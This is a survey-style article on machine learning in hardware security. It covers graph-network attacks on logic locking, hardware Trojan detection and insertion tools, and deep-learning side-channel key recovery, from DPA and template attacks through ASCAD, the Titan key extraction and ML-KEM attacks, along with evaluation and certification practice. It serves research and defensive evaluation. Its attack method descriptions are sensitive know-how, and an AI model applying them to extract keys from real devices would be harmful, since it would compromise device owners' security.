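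*MuxLink*, by the GNNUnlock researchers Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2021), soon broke D-MUX. It treated each hidden connection as a missing link, much as a social network suggests people a user may know. The model learned from the unlocked parts of the same circuit how gates were usually connected, then picked which of the two wires fitted better. On average it recovered 96.87% of the key bits over 64 circuits locked with D-MUX or a similar scheme, and longer keys gave little extra protection.

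For a 256-bit key, that average leaves about eight bits wrong or undecided. The smaller circuits recovered from D-MUX differed from the originals in 3.39% of their output bits on average, so a factory could not simply sell the copies. The test circuits were also small. The largest in one of the *GNNUnlock* test sets had about 12,000 gates, while a modern processor has billions of transistors. But a real chip's size may not protect it, since MuxLink did better on larger circuits, where the lock changes a smaller share of the design.

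Both teams' code is public, so a designer can test a lock with the same program a dishonest factory would use. According to *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022), the two attacks suit different kinds of lock, and an attacker could combine them against a chip that uses both kinds. A designer therefore gains little by combining schemes that have each been broken.

### Finding hardware Trojans

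A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip, often designed to stay inactive until a rare event triggers it. Someone could add one at the factory or in a block of circuitry bought from another company. Many older detection methods compare the suspect chip with a copy known to be clean, which the buyer may not have. A graph neural network can search for suspicious structure without a clean copy, in much the same way that GNNUnlock finds a lock.

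*Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports finding 97% of Trojans in designs written as source code, taking about 21 milliseconds per design. After software translated the designs into individual gates, the detection rate fell to 84% and the time rose to nearly 14 seconds. The paper's combined scores imply that about 9% of alarms were false for source code and 12% for gates. Real designs probably contain Trojans far less often than the test set did, so a larger share of alarms would be false in practice.

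*Golden Reference-Free Hardware Trojan Localization using Graph Convolutional Network* (2022) picked out the malicious gates with a false alarm rate below 0.009%. If that rate held for a design with a million harmless gates, an engineer would have a manageable number of false alarms to check, fewer than 90. The reported accuracy of 99.6% is less informative, because nearly all gates are harmless and a program that flagged no gates at all would also score well.

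It is much less certain that these rates would hold on unfamiliar designs. The detection study trained and tested its models on an expanded version of a public benchmark collection, and it notes that how well they generalise depends on how much data they have seen. The memory needed for gate-level graphs also limited the size of the model. An attacker can study the same collection and build something that doesn't resemble it.

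Language models are now used both to find hardware Trojans and to insert them. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses one to convert a design's source code into numbers that a classifier can search for Trojans line by line. The paper also presents a dataset of more than 17,000 designs containing four families of Trojan. *LATENT* (2025) uses a language model to insert Trojans into analog circuits and refine them through feedback, and *TrojanGYM* (2026) adapts the Trojans it inserts in response to a detector. These insertion tools give defenders harder and more varied tests than a fixed collection can, but they also automate part of a saboteur's work.

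## Neural networks that read keys from power and radio signals, 2011 to 2020

For more than a decade, analysts used ordinary statistics to recover keys from a chip's power use or radio emission. These methods worked best when the recorded signals lined up and the analyst knew which moments to examine. Neural networks needed less of this preparation, which made them useful to test laboratories and potentially to criminals.

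### Power analysis before machine learning

The cryptographer Paul Kocher announced the main technique, differential power analysis, in June 1998. Kocher (1998) wrote that his company had tried it on many smart cards (cards with a built-in chip, such as bank cards) and found all of them vulnerable. The company said in a statement on the website of Rambus, which later owned it, that it had been working with card makers for a year and a half to address the attacks.

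Kocher, Jaffe and Jun explained how to recover a key from power measurements in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), using DES as their example. DES feeds six key bits at a time into each of its substitution tables, so there are only 64 possibilities to test per table. The analyst records the chip's power use during many encryptions with the same key. For each of the 64 guesses, the analyst calculates what one bit inside the chip would have been during each encryption and sorts the traces into a pile for 0 and a pile for 1. The analyst then averages each pile and subtracts one average from the other.

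A wrong guess predicts the bit correctly only about half the time, so the two piles are more or less random, and the difference between their averages shrinks towards zero as the number of traces grows. With the right guess, the difference has a spike at the moment when the chip handled that bit. Kocher and colleagues could see the spike with 1,000 traces. In a more detailed measurement with 10,000 traces, a single bit changed the current by about 40 millionths of an ampere, while the normal variation at that point was several times larger. Repeating the test for all eight tables gives 48 of the 56 key bits, which leaves 256 keys to try. The team had extracted keys from almost 50 products.

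This method assumes nothing about the noise except that it averages out. It also assumes that the average power depends on the predicted bit, that each step of the computation appears at the same point in every trace, and that the chip uses one key long enough to collect the traces needed. A designer can therefore resist it by changing keys often.

In *Template Attacks* (2002), Chari, Rao and Rohatgi showed that this defence could fail. Their attack needs a second, identical device that the attacker can program. The attacker records perhaps a thousand traces for each possible value of a small part of the key, then computes a template for each value. Each template consists of the average signal and a description of the noise, including how the noise at one point varies with the noise at another. The attacker then records a trace from the target and picks the template under which that trace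 is most probable.

They tested this on RC4, a cipher whose internal state changes so quickly that an attacker gets only one useful trace. When they treated 42 points from each trace separately, they confused similar key bytes up to 35% of the time. After also modelling how the points varied together, they identified the right byte among ten deliberately similar ones 99.3% of the time, and they estimated a success rate of about 95% across all 256 values. They also picked up a usable radio signal 15 feet from a closed server but did not carry out a full attack on it.

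Chari and colleagues called the template attack the strongest possible side-channel attack in the information-theoretic sense. That holds only if the attacker's model of the noise is right, and theirs assumed a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which is the bell curve extended to many measurements at once. A template for n points in a trace also requires estimating (n² + 3n)/2 numbers, which is 945 for 42 points but 246,050 for 700. Analysts therefore had to choose a few good points beforehand and could miss information elsewhere in the trace.

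### The first trials

In 2011 two Belgian teams tried machine learning methods that don't assume the measurements follow a bell curve. In *Side channel attack*, Lerman, Bontempi and Markowitch (2011) attacked a programmable chip running triple DES. They collected 400 traces for each of the 128 possible values of a key byte, which has only seven secret bits in DES. Their best method was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It had a 15.33% chance of recovering the byte, compared with 5.80% for templates and 0.78% for blind guessing.

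The improvement was probably smaller than it looks. Both figures were calculated by multiplying the success rates for the seven bits, which is valid only if errors on different bits are unrelated. The team had also chosen the random forest because it was the best of ten combinations on that same byte. If its success rate for each bit is averaged over all 24 bytes of the key, the product is only about 4%, although the team recorded that larger set with a less capable oscilloscope.

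In *Machine Learning in Side-Channel Analysis*, Hospodar, Gierlichs and colleagues (2011) applied a support vector machine, which finds a boundary between two groups of examples, to 5,000 traces from an unprotected AES chip. They did not try to recover a key. The support vector machine identified a single bit correctly 74% of the time and distinguished bytes with few ones from bytes with many 99.3% of the time. Its accuracy in telling whether the number of ones was odd or even ranged from 49.9% to 99% depending on its settings, so an evaluator who chose the wrong settings would have concluded that the chip did not leak this information.

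### From probabilities to a key

All of these profiled attacks treat reading a trace as a classification problem. In attacks on AES, the model usually predicts an intermediate value instead of the key byte. This value is often the output of the cipher's substitution table for a message byte combined with the key byte. Benadjila, Prouff and colleagues explain in *Deep learning for side-channel analysis and introduction to ASCAD database* (2019) that a model trained on the key would also have to learn the table, which the analyst already knows.

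The analyst also knows the message byte, so each key candidate implies one particular intermediate value for each trace. If pᵢ(k) is the probability that the model gives, on trace i, to the value implied by candidate k, then the candidate's score after n traces is

score(k) = log p₁(k) + log p₂(k) + … + log pₙ(k).

Adding logarithms puts the candidates in the same order as multiplying the probabilities, but avoids numbers too small for a computer to store. Here is an invented example with four candidates, in which C is the true key:

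| Candidate | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 | Product | Score (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.008 | −2.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.012 | −1.92 |
| C (true key) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.018 | −1.74 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.008 | −2.10 |

C's key rank is 3 after one trace. After two it is 2, because B's product is 0.12 and C's is 0.06. After three it is 1. The model gave its highest score to a wrong candidate on every trace, but different wrong candidates scored well on different traces, while C was always close behind.

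One attack may succeed through luck, so an evaluator repeats it with different traces and averages the correct key's rank. This average is called the guessing entropy. For a key byte, which has 256 candidates, it is about 128.5 if the model has learned nothing and 1 if the attack always works. Some authors count ranks from 0, so 0 means success. The evaluator plots guessing entropy against the number of traces. A steadily falling line is a bad sign for the chip even if it hasn't reached 1, because an attacker could collect more traces.

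Very different results can also have the same average. If nine attacks out of ten rank the true key first and the tenth ranks it 91st, the guessing entropy is 10, the same as if all ten had ranked it tenth. Evaluators therefore often report the success rate as well, which is the share of attacks that rank the key first. It is 90% in the first case and zero in the second.

Picek, Perin and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that only someone who already knows the key can compute these measures. An attacker has to try the top candidates until one works, but that is often easy. If the true value of each of the 16 bytes of an AES-128 key is among the top four candidates, there are at most 4¹⁶ whole keys (about 4.3 billion), which a computer can try quickly.

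### Traces that don't line up

Chip makers had long used unstable clocks and random delays to misalign the traces. Analysts realigned the traces before attacking, which took skill and sometimes failed.

Cagli, Dumas and Prouff (2017), in *Convolutional Neural Networks with Data Augmentation against Jitter-Based Countermeasures*, left the traces as they were. A convolutional network slides the same small filters along the whole trace, so it can recognise a pattern even when its position shifts. It also learns how much weight to give each point during training, so the analyst doesn't have to choose the points. But such a network has many adjustable values (869,341 in one experiment) and can easily memorise a small set of examples.

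To address this, the team misaligned the training traces further by adding randomly shifted copies of each one, so that the network could not rely on where anything was. This is a form of data augmentation, which was already common in image recognition.

They tested it on a small microcontroller running part of AES, with a random delay before the leaking operation. The network had to predict the number of ones in the output byte, from zero to eight. Nine possible counts and 128 possible delays made 1,152 combinations, and the team used only 1,000 training traces so that the training set could not include them all.

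| Copies used in training | Correct on training traces | Correct on new traces | Traces needed to find the key byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 27.0% | more than 1,000 |
| Slightly shifted | 100% | 31.8% | 101 |
| Strongly shifted | 98.4% | 78.0% | 7 |

The last column gives the number of traces after which the guessing entropy, estimated from ten attacks, stays at 1. The 27% accuracy in the first row is worthless, because about 27% of all bytes contain exactly four ones and the network had learned to output "four" almost every time. More surprisingly, accuracy in the second row rose by less than five percentage points, but the number of traces needed fell at least tenfold. Cagli and colleagues used results like these to argue that evaluators should not judge an attack by accuracy alone, since accuracy measures only whether the model's top-ranked answer is correct.

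The team did not consider random delays much of an obstacle to a modern attacker, and meant this experiment mainly as a check. Unstable clocks were the harder problem because they stretch some parts of a trace and squeeze others. The team reported that the method also worked against simulated clock variation and on a modern secure chip. Designers therefore cannot rely on misalignment as the main protection.

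Data for neural networks is usually prepared in some way, although people sometimes say the networks need no preparation. Picek and colleagues note that nearly everyone rescales the measurements first, and that many public datasets contain only the part of the trace already known to matter. One study they review found that aligning the traces still helped.

### Masked values

Masking is a tougher defence because no single moment in the trace depends on the secret. For example, a secret bit may be split into two random shares, which the chip handles at different moments, drawing slightly more power than average for a 1 and slightly less for a 0. If the secret bit is 0, the shares match, so the power is above average at both moments or below average at both. If it is 1, the shares differ, so the power is above average at one moment and below at the other. Multiplying the two deviations from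 average therefore tends to give a positive number when the secret bit is 0 and a negative number when it is 1.

Kocher and colleagues had already mentioned attacks that combine several points in this way. The right points are hard to find, because a trace with 700 points has 244,650 pairs and one with 100,000 has about five billion. A neural network can learn a suitable combination from labelled examples, because its layers do more than add up weighted inputs. In a 2016 study, Houssem Maghrebi and others found that several kinds of deep network did as well as templates or better, and also broke a masked implementation. Picek and colleagues credit this study with the first use of convolutional networks in the field.

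Chip makers then began to ask whether masking still worked. In *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning for Side-Channel Analysis*, Masure, Dumas and Prouff (2019) proved that masking and shuffling (carrying out operations in a random order) remain sound against deep learning. A network may spare the analyst from searching the traces for the right points, but it cannot extract information that the traces don't contain. Later experiments fit this. In *Side-Channel Analysis with Deep Learning*, Weissbart (2025) found that even small networks could recover the key from one masked AES implementation. But a network that broke an unprotected version of the newer cipher Ascon could not recover the whole key from a masked version.

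### ASCAD

By 2017 several teams had reported good results with neural networks, but they often kept their settings secret, so others could not repeat the work or tell whether a better result came from a better method or an easier chip. To solve this problem, Prouff, Strullu and colleagues (2018) released a shared set of traces called ASCAD with *Study of Deep Learning Techniques for Side-Channel Analysis*, along with the chip's source code and some example programs. The team came from ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, and the French research organisation CEA.

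ASCAD contains 60,000 recordings of the radio emission from an 8-bit microcontroller running a masked version of AES. Each recording had 100,000 points, and the team kept 700 that covered the leaks from the shares of one key byte. They modelled the dataset on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had long used to compare image classifiers. Like MNIST, it has separate examples for training and testing.

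The team then compared several methods on it. VGG-16, a network designed to recognise photographs, worked well after small changes, while two newer image networks failed. On aligned traces, templates did about as well as the team's best convolutional network. When the team shifted each trace by up to 100 points, templates failed and the convolutional network still worked. Deep learning's main advantage in this test was its tolerance of misalignment, since the older statistical methods could also handle the masking. In the journal version, Benadjila and colleagues said they could not formally explain most of their final settings and did not claim they were the best possible.

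A researcher with a new method could now test it on the same traces as everyone else and report how many traces it needed to reach a guessing entropy of 1. Picek and colleagues counted 183 papers on deep learning for side-channel attacks in six years, and describe ASCAD as the de facto standard dataset. By the time of their survey, very small networks could recover its key byte from a single trace. The chip had not changed, so the methods must have improved, but researchers had also spent years adapting them to this one set of recordings.

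ASCAD has some weaknesses as a test of masking. The team located the 700 points using the values of the random masks, which an outside attacker would not normally know. Other researchers later found that some key bytes leak in ways they did not expect from a protected implementation. The recordings for training and testing also come from the same device, whereas a real attacker would usually have to train on one device and attack another.

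*Side Channel Analysis against the ANSSI's protected AES implementation on ARM* (Masure and Strullu, 2021) introduced ASCADv2, a harder successor to the ASCAD dataset. According to ANSSI, it covers 800,000 encryptions on a 32-bit chip protected by masking and shuffling. Picek and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the dataset could be challenging for an attacker who didn't know the shares, but easy for one who did. They knew of only one team that had published results on it.

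Most of this work concerned AES. Digital signatures are a different problem because some schemes use a new secret value for each signature, so the attacker gets only one trace per secret. Weissbart trained a convolutional network to recover such a value from a single run of the signature scheme EdDSA on a 32-bit microcontroller. The network was more efficient than the other profiling methods tested. Limiting how often the device used a secret gave no protection in this case, much as Chari and colleagues had found with RC4.

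### Attacks without a practice device

In 2019 Benjamin Timon published a way to use neural networks without first training on a device whose key is known. Picek and colleagues describe it as a cross between differential power analysis and supervised learning, which is training on labelled examples.

The attacker doesn't know the key, so can't label the traces correctly. For each possible value of a key byte, Timon's method computes the intermediate value that every trace would have if that guess were right, then trains a network using those values as labels. The network can learn something from the right guess's labels because they fit the traces, but it mostly can't learn from the inconsistent labels that a wrong guess produces. The guess whose network trains best is probably the correct key byte. Kocher and colleagues used the same logic in 1999, but they measured the difference between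 two averages instead of training a network.

The attack requires training about 256 networks for one byte of an AES key, or 4,096 for all 16 bytes. It can also need many more traces from the target than a profiled attack. But it can do better than ordinary differential power analysis on a chip with countermeasures, and a designer can't stop it by keeping programmable copies of the chip from outsiders.

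### How defenders find leaks and test chips

A designer often needs to know only whether a chip leaks at all, not how an attacker would extract the key. The usual test compares two groups of traces, for example one recorded with the same message every time and another with random messages. If the groups differ statistically, the chip's power use depends on its data. The standard version of the test is prone to false alarms and missed leaks.

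Thorben Moos and others replaced the statistics with a neural network trained to tell the two groups apart. Even a weak network can provide strong evidence of a difference. Suppose it classifies 10,000 new traces, half from each group. Guessing would get about 5,000 right, with a standard deviation of 50. If the trained network gets 5,300 right, its accuracy is only 53%, but the result is six standard deviations above chance and almost certainly means that the groups differ. Because the network takes the whole trace as input, it can also detect a leak spread over several moments, as in a masked chip.

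Valence Cristiani and others used a network to estimate how much information a set of traces contains about the secret. Masure and colleagues found that the error a network minimises in ordinary training can also be converted into an estimate of the information leaking from the chip, and that this estimate improves with more data. Evaluators can therefore estimate the leak from the same training run they use for an attack.

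It isn't yet clear that networks are better than the older statistics at detecting leaks. Picek and colleagues found few studies of the question as of 2023. A network badly suited to the chip may miss a leak and make the chip look safe. The test by Moos and others gives one result for a whole set of traces, so the designer can't use it to find which moment to fix.

Gradient visualisation can help locate the moments when a chip handled the secret. The analyst calculates how much a trained network's error would change if each point in the trace moved slightly. The points with the largest effect are likely to be those moments, and a designer can match them to particular instructions in the program. Cagli (2019) covered the technique in *Classifying Side-Channel Desynchronized Signals with Convolutional Neural Networks*, a talk given on behalf of CEA's security evaluation laboratory in Grenoble.

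Under Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluations, a chip's rating depends partly on how much time and effort a successful attack takes. A laboratory that uses an outdated method will overestimate both. This problem predates neural networks, as Kocher and colleagues reported in 1999 that several vulnerable products had passed reviews that processed their data naively. They recommended letting reviewers switch off random timing during tests so that it could not hide a leak.

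Unlike most attackers, evaluators work with the manufacturer, can often set the key, and may know the random values used for masking. Their results are therefore close to the worst case, and an outsider will usually need more traces. But using a neural network introduces a new source of error. In the random-delay experiment by Cagli and colleagues, a laboratory that trained only on the original traces would have failed to find the key with 1,000 attack traces, and might have passed a chip whose key can be found with seven.

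## From laboratory data to real products, 2021 to 2026

In most published neural-network attacks, the researchers had programmed the target chip themselves and knew its key. Products are harder to attack because their makers keep the software secret, the owner often can't read the key, and a thief may have the device for only a few hours. Researchers have since attacked a commercial security key and several software versions of ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard for agreeing on keys. Some of these attacks required machine learning, while others did not use it.

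### The Titan security key

The Google Titan Security Key is a small device that people use alongside a password to log in to websites. It holds a separate private key for each account and signs a challenge from the website, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. In September 2018 a Google researcher gave a conference talk promoting side-channel attacks based on machine learning, and ended by advertising Titan. Victor Lomne and Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab asked whether Google had tried these attacks on Titan, and received a sample of the device but no clear answer.

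Lomne and Roche (2021), in *A Side Journey to Titan*, reported that they had extracted a private key from it. Titan signs with ECDSA, which needs a new secret number for each signature. An attacker who learns a few bits of enough of these numbers can calculate the private key by solving a lattice problem. (Post-quantum schemes rely on much larger lattice problems that nobody can solve.)

Even Titan's owner can't read its private keys, so the pair practised on a smart card they nicknamed Rhea, which ran the same cryptographic software from the chip maker NXP and let them choose the key. They used machine learning for one step, extracting partial information about the secret numbers from the chip's radio emission. Their unsupervised method sorted the measurements into groups without labelled examples. They needed 4,000 signatures to recover the key from Rhea and 6,000 from Titan.

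To use this attack, a thief would need the victim's password and several hours alone with the device. The thief would also have to open the chip's package, use about €10,000 of equipment and write custom software, then return the device before the victim noticed. Lomne and Roche did not demonstrate returning the device unnoticed, and they left to future work the problem of opening the casing without damaging it. The thief could then log in to that account until the victim cancelled the key. A website can limit the harm by checking a counter that goes up with each login, because the counts on the original and the clone will soon differ.

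NinjaLab reported the flaw to Google, NXP, the device's manufacturer Feitian, and the French and German security agencies on 1 October 2020, and published its findings on 7 January 2021. NXP confirmed that the flaw affected every version of its elliptic-curve software up to 2.9 on two families of chips. Other security keys, including Yubico's YubiKey Neo, also used these chips. Google credited the researchers but paid no reward because it considered the flaw NXP's problem. Lomne and Roche proposed two changes to the software, but Google had described Titan's firmware as permanently sealed into the chip, so keys already sold presumably stayed vulnerable.

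Google said that the attack did not materially weaken Titan's protection against remote attackers, according to PortSwigger's *This NXP side-channel attack can clone Google Titan 2FA keys*. Lomne and Roche agreed that a Titan was still much safer than no security key. They advised people who might face a determined attacker to switch to another model.

### How laboratories rate an attack

Roche, Lomne and colleagues noted in a presentation, also called *A Side Journey to Titan*, that Rhea received a Common Criteria certificate at level EAL5+ in 2015. The seven EAL levels describe how rigorously a laboratory has checked the maker's claims, so a higher level does not necessarily mean a more secure product. Laboratories rate the difficulty of an attack on a separate scale, with points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment needed to find the attack, and further points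 for those needed to repeat it. A higher total means a harder attack and a more resistant device.

Lomne and Roche scored their own attack under these rules:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 (over four months) | 3 (under a day) |
| Expertise | 7 (expertise in several fields) | 4 (one expert) |
| Inside knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
| Number of devices | 0 (fewer than ten) | 0 |
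| Samples with known keys | 0 | not scored |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 11 |

The sum is 27, which means the device resists attackers with "moderate" potential. Titan's chip would have failed a test at the top level, "high". NinjaLab scored known-key samples at zero even though it had developed the attack on Rhea, which was on open sale. The certificates for these NXP chips and their software had already lapsed, so the rating put no certificate at risk.

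The European Union's certification scheme still uses this system. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes the system as a way to express the total effort needed for a successful attack. Slides from the industry association GlobalPlatform (2026) describe the same rules.

Machine learning can change a product's rating if it saves the attacker time. Picek, Heuser and colleagues, in *Profiled Side-channel Analysis in the Efficient Attacker Framework*, list the points for time spent preparing an attack as 0 for under an hour, 1 for under a day, 2 for under a week, 3 for under a month and 5 for anything longer. A method that reduced the work from five weeks to six days would lower an unchanged chip's score by three points. The method might also reduce the expertise required.

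### Kyber and the headlines

*Breaking a Fifth-Order Masked Implementation of CRYSTALS-Kyber by Copy-Paste*, by Dubrova, Ngo and Gärtner, reported a side-channel attack on a software implementation of Kyber, the post-quantum encryption scheme that NIST had selected in 2022. The attack did not affect the mathematics of Kyber, but in early 2023 some news headlines announced that AI had broken a post-quantum encryption standard. The Hacker News correctly described the flaw as a vulnerability in "a specific implementation". NIST published the Kyber standard, under the name ML-KEM, in August 2024.

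In Kyber, a sender encrypts a random 256-bit message with the recipient's public key, and both sides derive a shared key from the message. The attack recovers this message from the power the recipient's chip uses while processing it. An attacker who can recover carefully chosen messages can also work out the long-term private key.

The team wanted to know whether splitting the secret into more shares would stop the attack. They found no public version of Kyber with more than two shares, so they took published two-share code and extended one procedure, rather than all of Kyber, to as many as six. The target was an ordinary microcontroller on a board made for such experiments.

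The attack relied mainly on neural networks, which learned to combine the leaks from all the shares without access to the random masks. A network trained from scratch was very unlikely to succeed with six shares, so the team copied part of a network trained on fewer shares, repeated a piece of it to cover the extra share, and continued the training. This is the "copy-paste" in the paper's title. The team also altered the encrypted input to move each message bit into a position where the chip leaked more.

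| Shares | Success on one bit | Success on the whole message |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 68.6% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 98.0% | 0.56% |

The last two columns differ so much because the attacker must get all 256 bits right. With six shares, the chance of that is about 0.98²⁵⁶, or 0.5%. Masking therefore made the attack harder, but the attacker could make the device process the same message repeatedly and take a majority vote on each bit. Each attempt used four recordings, one for each arrangement of the bits, so five repetitions took 20 recordings. They raised the success rate from 0.56% to 87%. Dubrova and colleagues think the vote worked so well because the chip chooses new masks on every run, which makes the errors more independent.

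The team trained its networks on 30,000 recordings from the same device it then attacked. A real attacker could do this too, because anyone can encrypt a known message with a Kyber public key and send it to the device. This produces labelled examples on the victim's own chip, so the attacker doesn't need a copy, but does need to control the device for long enough to collect them. Training on the victim's device would be a serious objection to an attack on AES, where the attacker doesn't know the key and can't label the recordings.

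A fairer objection is that the team broke six-share code it had written itself, so there was also no product to fix. Wang, Brisfors and Dubrova (2023) partly answered this by finding new leaks in another group's published implementation and recovering its secret key. That implementation used more than two shares, and it should have been harder to attack because it processed many bits at once.

### Ledger's measurements of ML-KEM

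Ledger, a French company that sells hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, has a security team called the Donjon. In 2026 the team measured the radio emissions from three open-source versions of ML-KEM running on the same type of general-purpose microcontroller. Its first paper on this work, *The Hidden Risk of Side-Channel Attacks on Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), used classical statistics. *Non-Profiled Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks on ML-KEM* then used neural networks, and *A Second-Order Side-Channel Attack on Masked Kyber768* used statistics again, on a protected version.

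| Software | Protection | Method | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pqm4, optimised for small chips | none | classical statistics | about 40 |
| Reference version by Kyber's designers | none | neural networks | about 400 |
| mkm4 | two shares | classical statistics on pairs of points | about 200 |

The first attack required less than a minute of recording. These figures are for one or two of the hundreds of numbers in an ML-KEM private key, and an attacker would have to repeat the analysis for the others.

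For the second attack, the team used Benjamin Timon's method of training one network per guess. Each number in the key has 3,329 possible values, so the team trained 3,329 networks for each number. The attack needed about ten times as many traces as the classical attack, though the two targeted different pieces of software. The team said the method did not require choosing a model of how the chip leaks, but they labelled the traces with the number of ones in a predicted value, which relies on the same assumption as the classical attack.

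The masked software, mkm4, is the two-share code that Dubrova's team had extended. Masking worked as intended against the simple attack, which found no sign of the secret at any single moment. The Donjon team then combined measurements from two moments, one for each share. Its first statistical model failed, and the attack succeeded only after the team worked out how the signals from the two shares should vary together. The team didn't need a neural network, though one might have found a suitable combination without this analysis.

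The figure of 200 traces also excludes much of the preparation. The team first recorded 100,000 runs to look for leaks, and it set the masks itself during part of this work. An outsider would have to find the right pair of moments without controlling the masks.

Neither unprotected version was meant to withstand power or radio measurements, so there was no flaw to patch in the usual sense. Ledger recommends combining masking with shuffled operations and random delays. It has an interest in this advice because it sells secure hardware, but its measurements support the advice. In September 2026, Magazin and Abdellatif released 200,000 traces for each of the three versions in *Open EM Side-Channel Dataset for ML-KEM (Kyber) Implementations*, so that researchers without measuring equipment could test attacks and defences.

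### Doubts about the laboratory results

A profiled attack normally needs a second device whose key is known. The Titan researchers were lucky to find a smart card with the same software. A manufacturer can make profiling much harder by selling its chips only inside finished products, with no way to set the key.

Two devices of the same model differ slightly, and a network may learn features specific to the one it was trained on. *Mind the Portability* (2020) pointed out that much of the research avoided this problem by using one device for both training and attack. *Investigating the portability problem for cross-device DL-SCA* compared 14 supposedly identical test boards and found that statistical measures of their manufacturing differences could indicate how well a trained network would perform on another board. More training traces don't always help, because the network may fit the training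 device even more closely. Temperature and other conditions also drift during a long recording session.

Choosing a network's settings causes a further problem. Researchers usually try many combinations and report the best, but Picek, Heuser and colleagues note that these researchers rarely say how hard it was to find. If they choose the settings by checking which network ranks the true key first on the target's traces, they are using information a real attacker wouldn't have. An attacker would have to choose settings using the practice device, without knowing whether they also suited the target.

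Few public datasets are also available. By 2021 deep learning attacks had succeeded on all of them, so another success on the same traces was weak evidence that a new method would work on an unfamiliar product. In a 2025 survey, Karayalçin, Krček and Picek report that the best methods can break several targets with a single trace, but that fully reproducing published results is difficult and requires a careful experimental set-up.

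The *Efficient Attacker Framework* tries to make comparisons fairer by counting the attacker's preparation. An evaluator sets a limit H on how many combinations of settings the attacker may try, and a target for the guessing entropy (the average rank of the true key), for example below 20. The evaluator then adds practice traces a few at a time, trying up to H combinations at each stage, until one of them meets the target. The result is

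the smallest N for which guessing entropy < 20,

where N is the number of practice traces. Suppose that one method reaches the target with 5,000 practice traces and another needs 50,000, with the same limit on settings. Both would break the chip in an experiment with 100,000 traces and might look equally good, but the first is a much more serious threat. The framework still needs a realistic choice of devices, since a low N means little if the practice traces came from the target itself.

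### Assuming the strongest attacker

Evaluators still have good reason to study attackers with unrealistic advantages. In *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues argue that the "best practical" attacker is hard to define because what counts as practical is subjective and changes over time. They propose starting with the strongest attacker, who knows the software, controls the keys and masks while practising the attack, and can switch off defences where the device allows it. The evaluator then removes these advantages one at a time and estimates how much harder the attack becomes.

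Olivier Bronchain and François-Xavier Standaert's main example is ANSSI's masked and shuffled AES software, which is also the basis of the ASCADv2 dataset. A standard leak test detected nothing in 100,000 measurements. Bronchain and Standaert then attacked the software knowing all of its code and, during practice, the random values. They dealt with each defence separately, using equipment that cost a few thousand euros, and needed under 2,000 measurements to reduce the 128-bit key to fewer than 2³² candidates. The leak test had therefore overestimated the number of measurements needed by a factor of at least 50.

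They did this with templates, the statistical method from 2002, rather than neural networks. Azouaoui and colleagues add that machine learning without knowledge of the code seemed unable to separate the defences in this way. A laboratory that simply trained a network on the traces could therefore have overestimated the chip's security too.

Bronchain and Standaert's attack would be much harder for an outsider, so their result makes the immediate danger look greater than it is. But the preparation may only need to be done once. NinjaLab took more than four months to develop the Titan attack and estimated that repeating it would take less than a day. It makes sense to certify a chip against the strongest attacker, and to use estimates like those in the *Efficient Attacker Framework* to judge how many people could attack it now.

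Both main certification systems fall short of this standard. Common Criteria laboratories attempt real attacks using a confidential list of methods kept by an industry group, but Azouaoui and colleagues found no scientific basis for what the list includes or leaves out. The strongest attack might combine methods that are not on the list.

The American system, FIPS 140-3, aims to keep testing cheap. For symmetric ciphers, it uses a leak test instead of an attack, with 10,000 traces at level 3 and 100,000 at level 4, the highest. The ANSSI software showed no leaks at 100,000 traces, so a similar product could plausibly pass at the highest level and still be broken by an attack that uses 2,000. Azouaoui and colleagues cite a statistical study that concluded the standard should require more traces.

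Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has published a guideline on evaluating resistance to machine-learning attacks. The guideline is part of AIS 46, the BSI's guidance on certifying products against side-channel attacks. The BSI wants to know whether machine-learning attacks are better or worse than classical ones in particular respects, and whether analysts can usefully combine the two.

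Measurements so far suggest that deep learning reduces the number of traces an attack needs on some targets but not others. Dubrova and colleagues cite an earlier study from their group in which deep learning extracted the key from a commercial SIM card with four traces instead of 400. Ledger's networks needed about ten times as many traces as a textbook method. A laboratory that tries only one approach could miss the better attack.

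Deep learning must also be worth the extra work. In *Strive to Fail*, a doctoral thesis on deep learning for evaluators, Rezaeezade (2026) points out that choosing a network's settings can use up the time saved on preparing traces, and that training can be unstable. The thesis studies ways to get reliable results without an extensive search for settings, including using larger training sets and combining several networks.

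### Finding out what a network has learned

When a network finds a key, the evaluator knows that the chip leaks but may not know where or how. The manufacturer then learns little more than that its product failed. In *It's Not Just a Phase* (2025), Karayalçin, Krček and Picek addressed this problem with mechanistic interpretability, which means examining a network's internal values to work out how it reaches its answers.

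Researchers studied networks attacking three public datasets of masked AES. On one of them, the network made no useful progress for about 15 passes through the training data, then improved until about the 40th, and again between about the 70th and 85th. After the first improvement, it could distinguish secret bytes with many 1 bits from those with few. After the second, it could also tell whether the number of 1 bits was odd or even.

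This gave the team a clue to how the network combined the two shares. The secret byte is the XOR of the shares, so a position where both have a one becomes a zero. If the shares contain a and b ones, and c of these are in the same positions, the number of ones in the secret is

a + b − 2c.

The last term is always even, so the secret has an odd number of ones exactly when a + b is odd. For example, shares with three and four ones always give a secret with an odd number of ones. A network that can estimate a and b from the trace can therefore determine whether the secret's count is odd or even without c.

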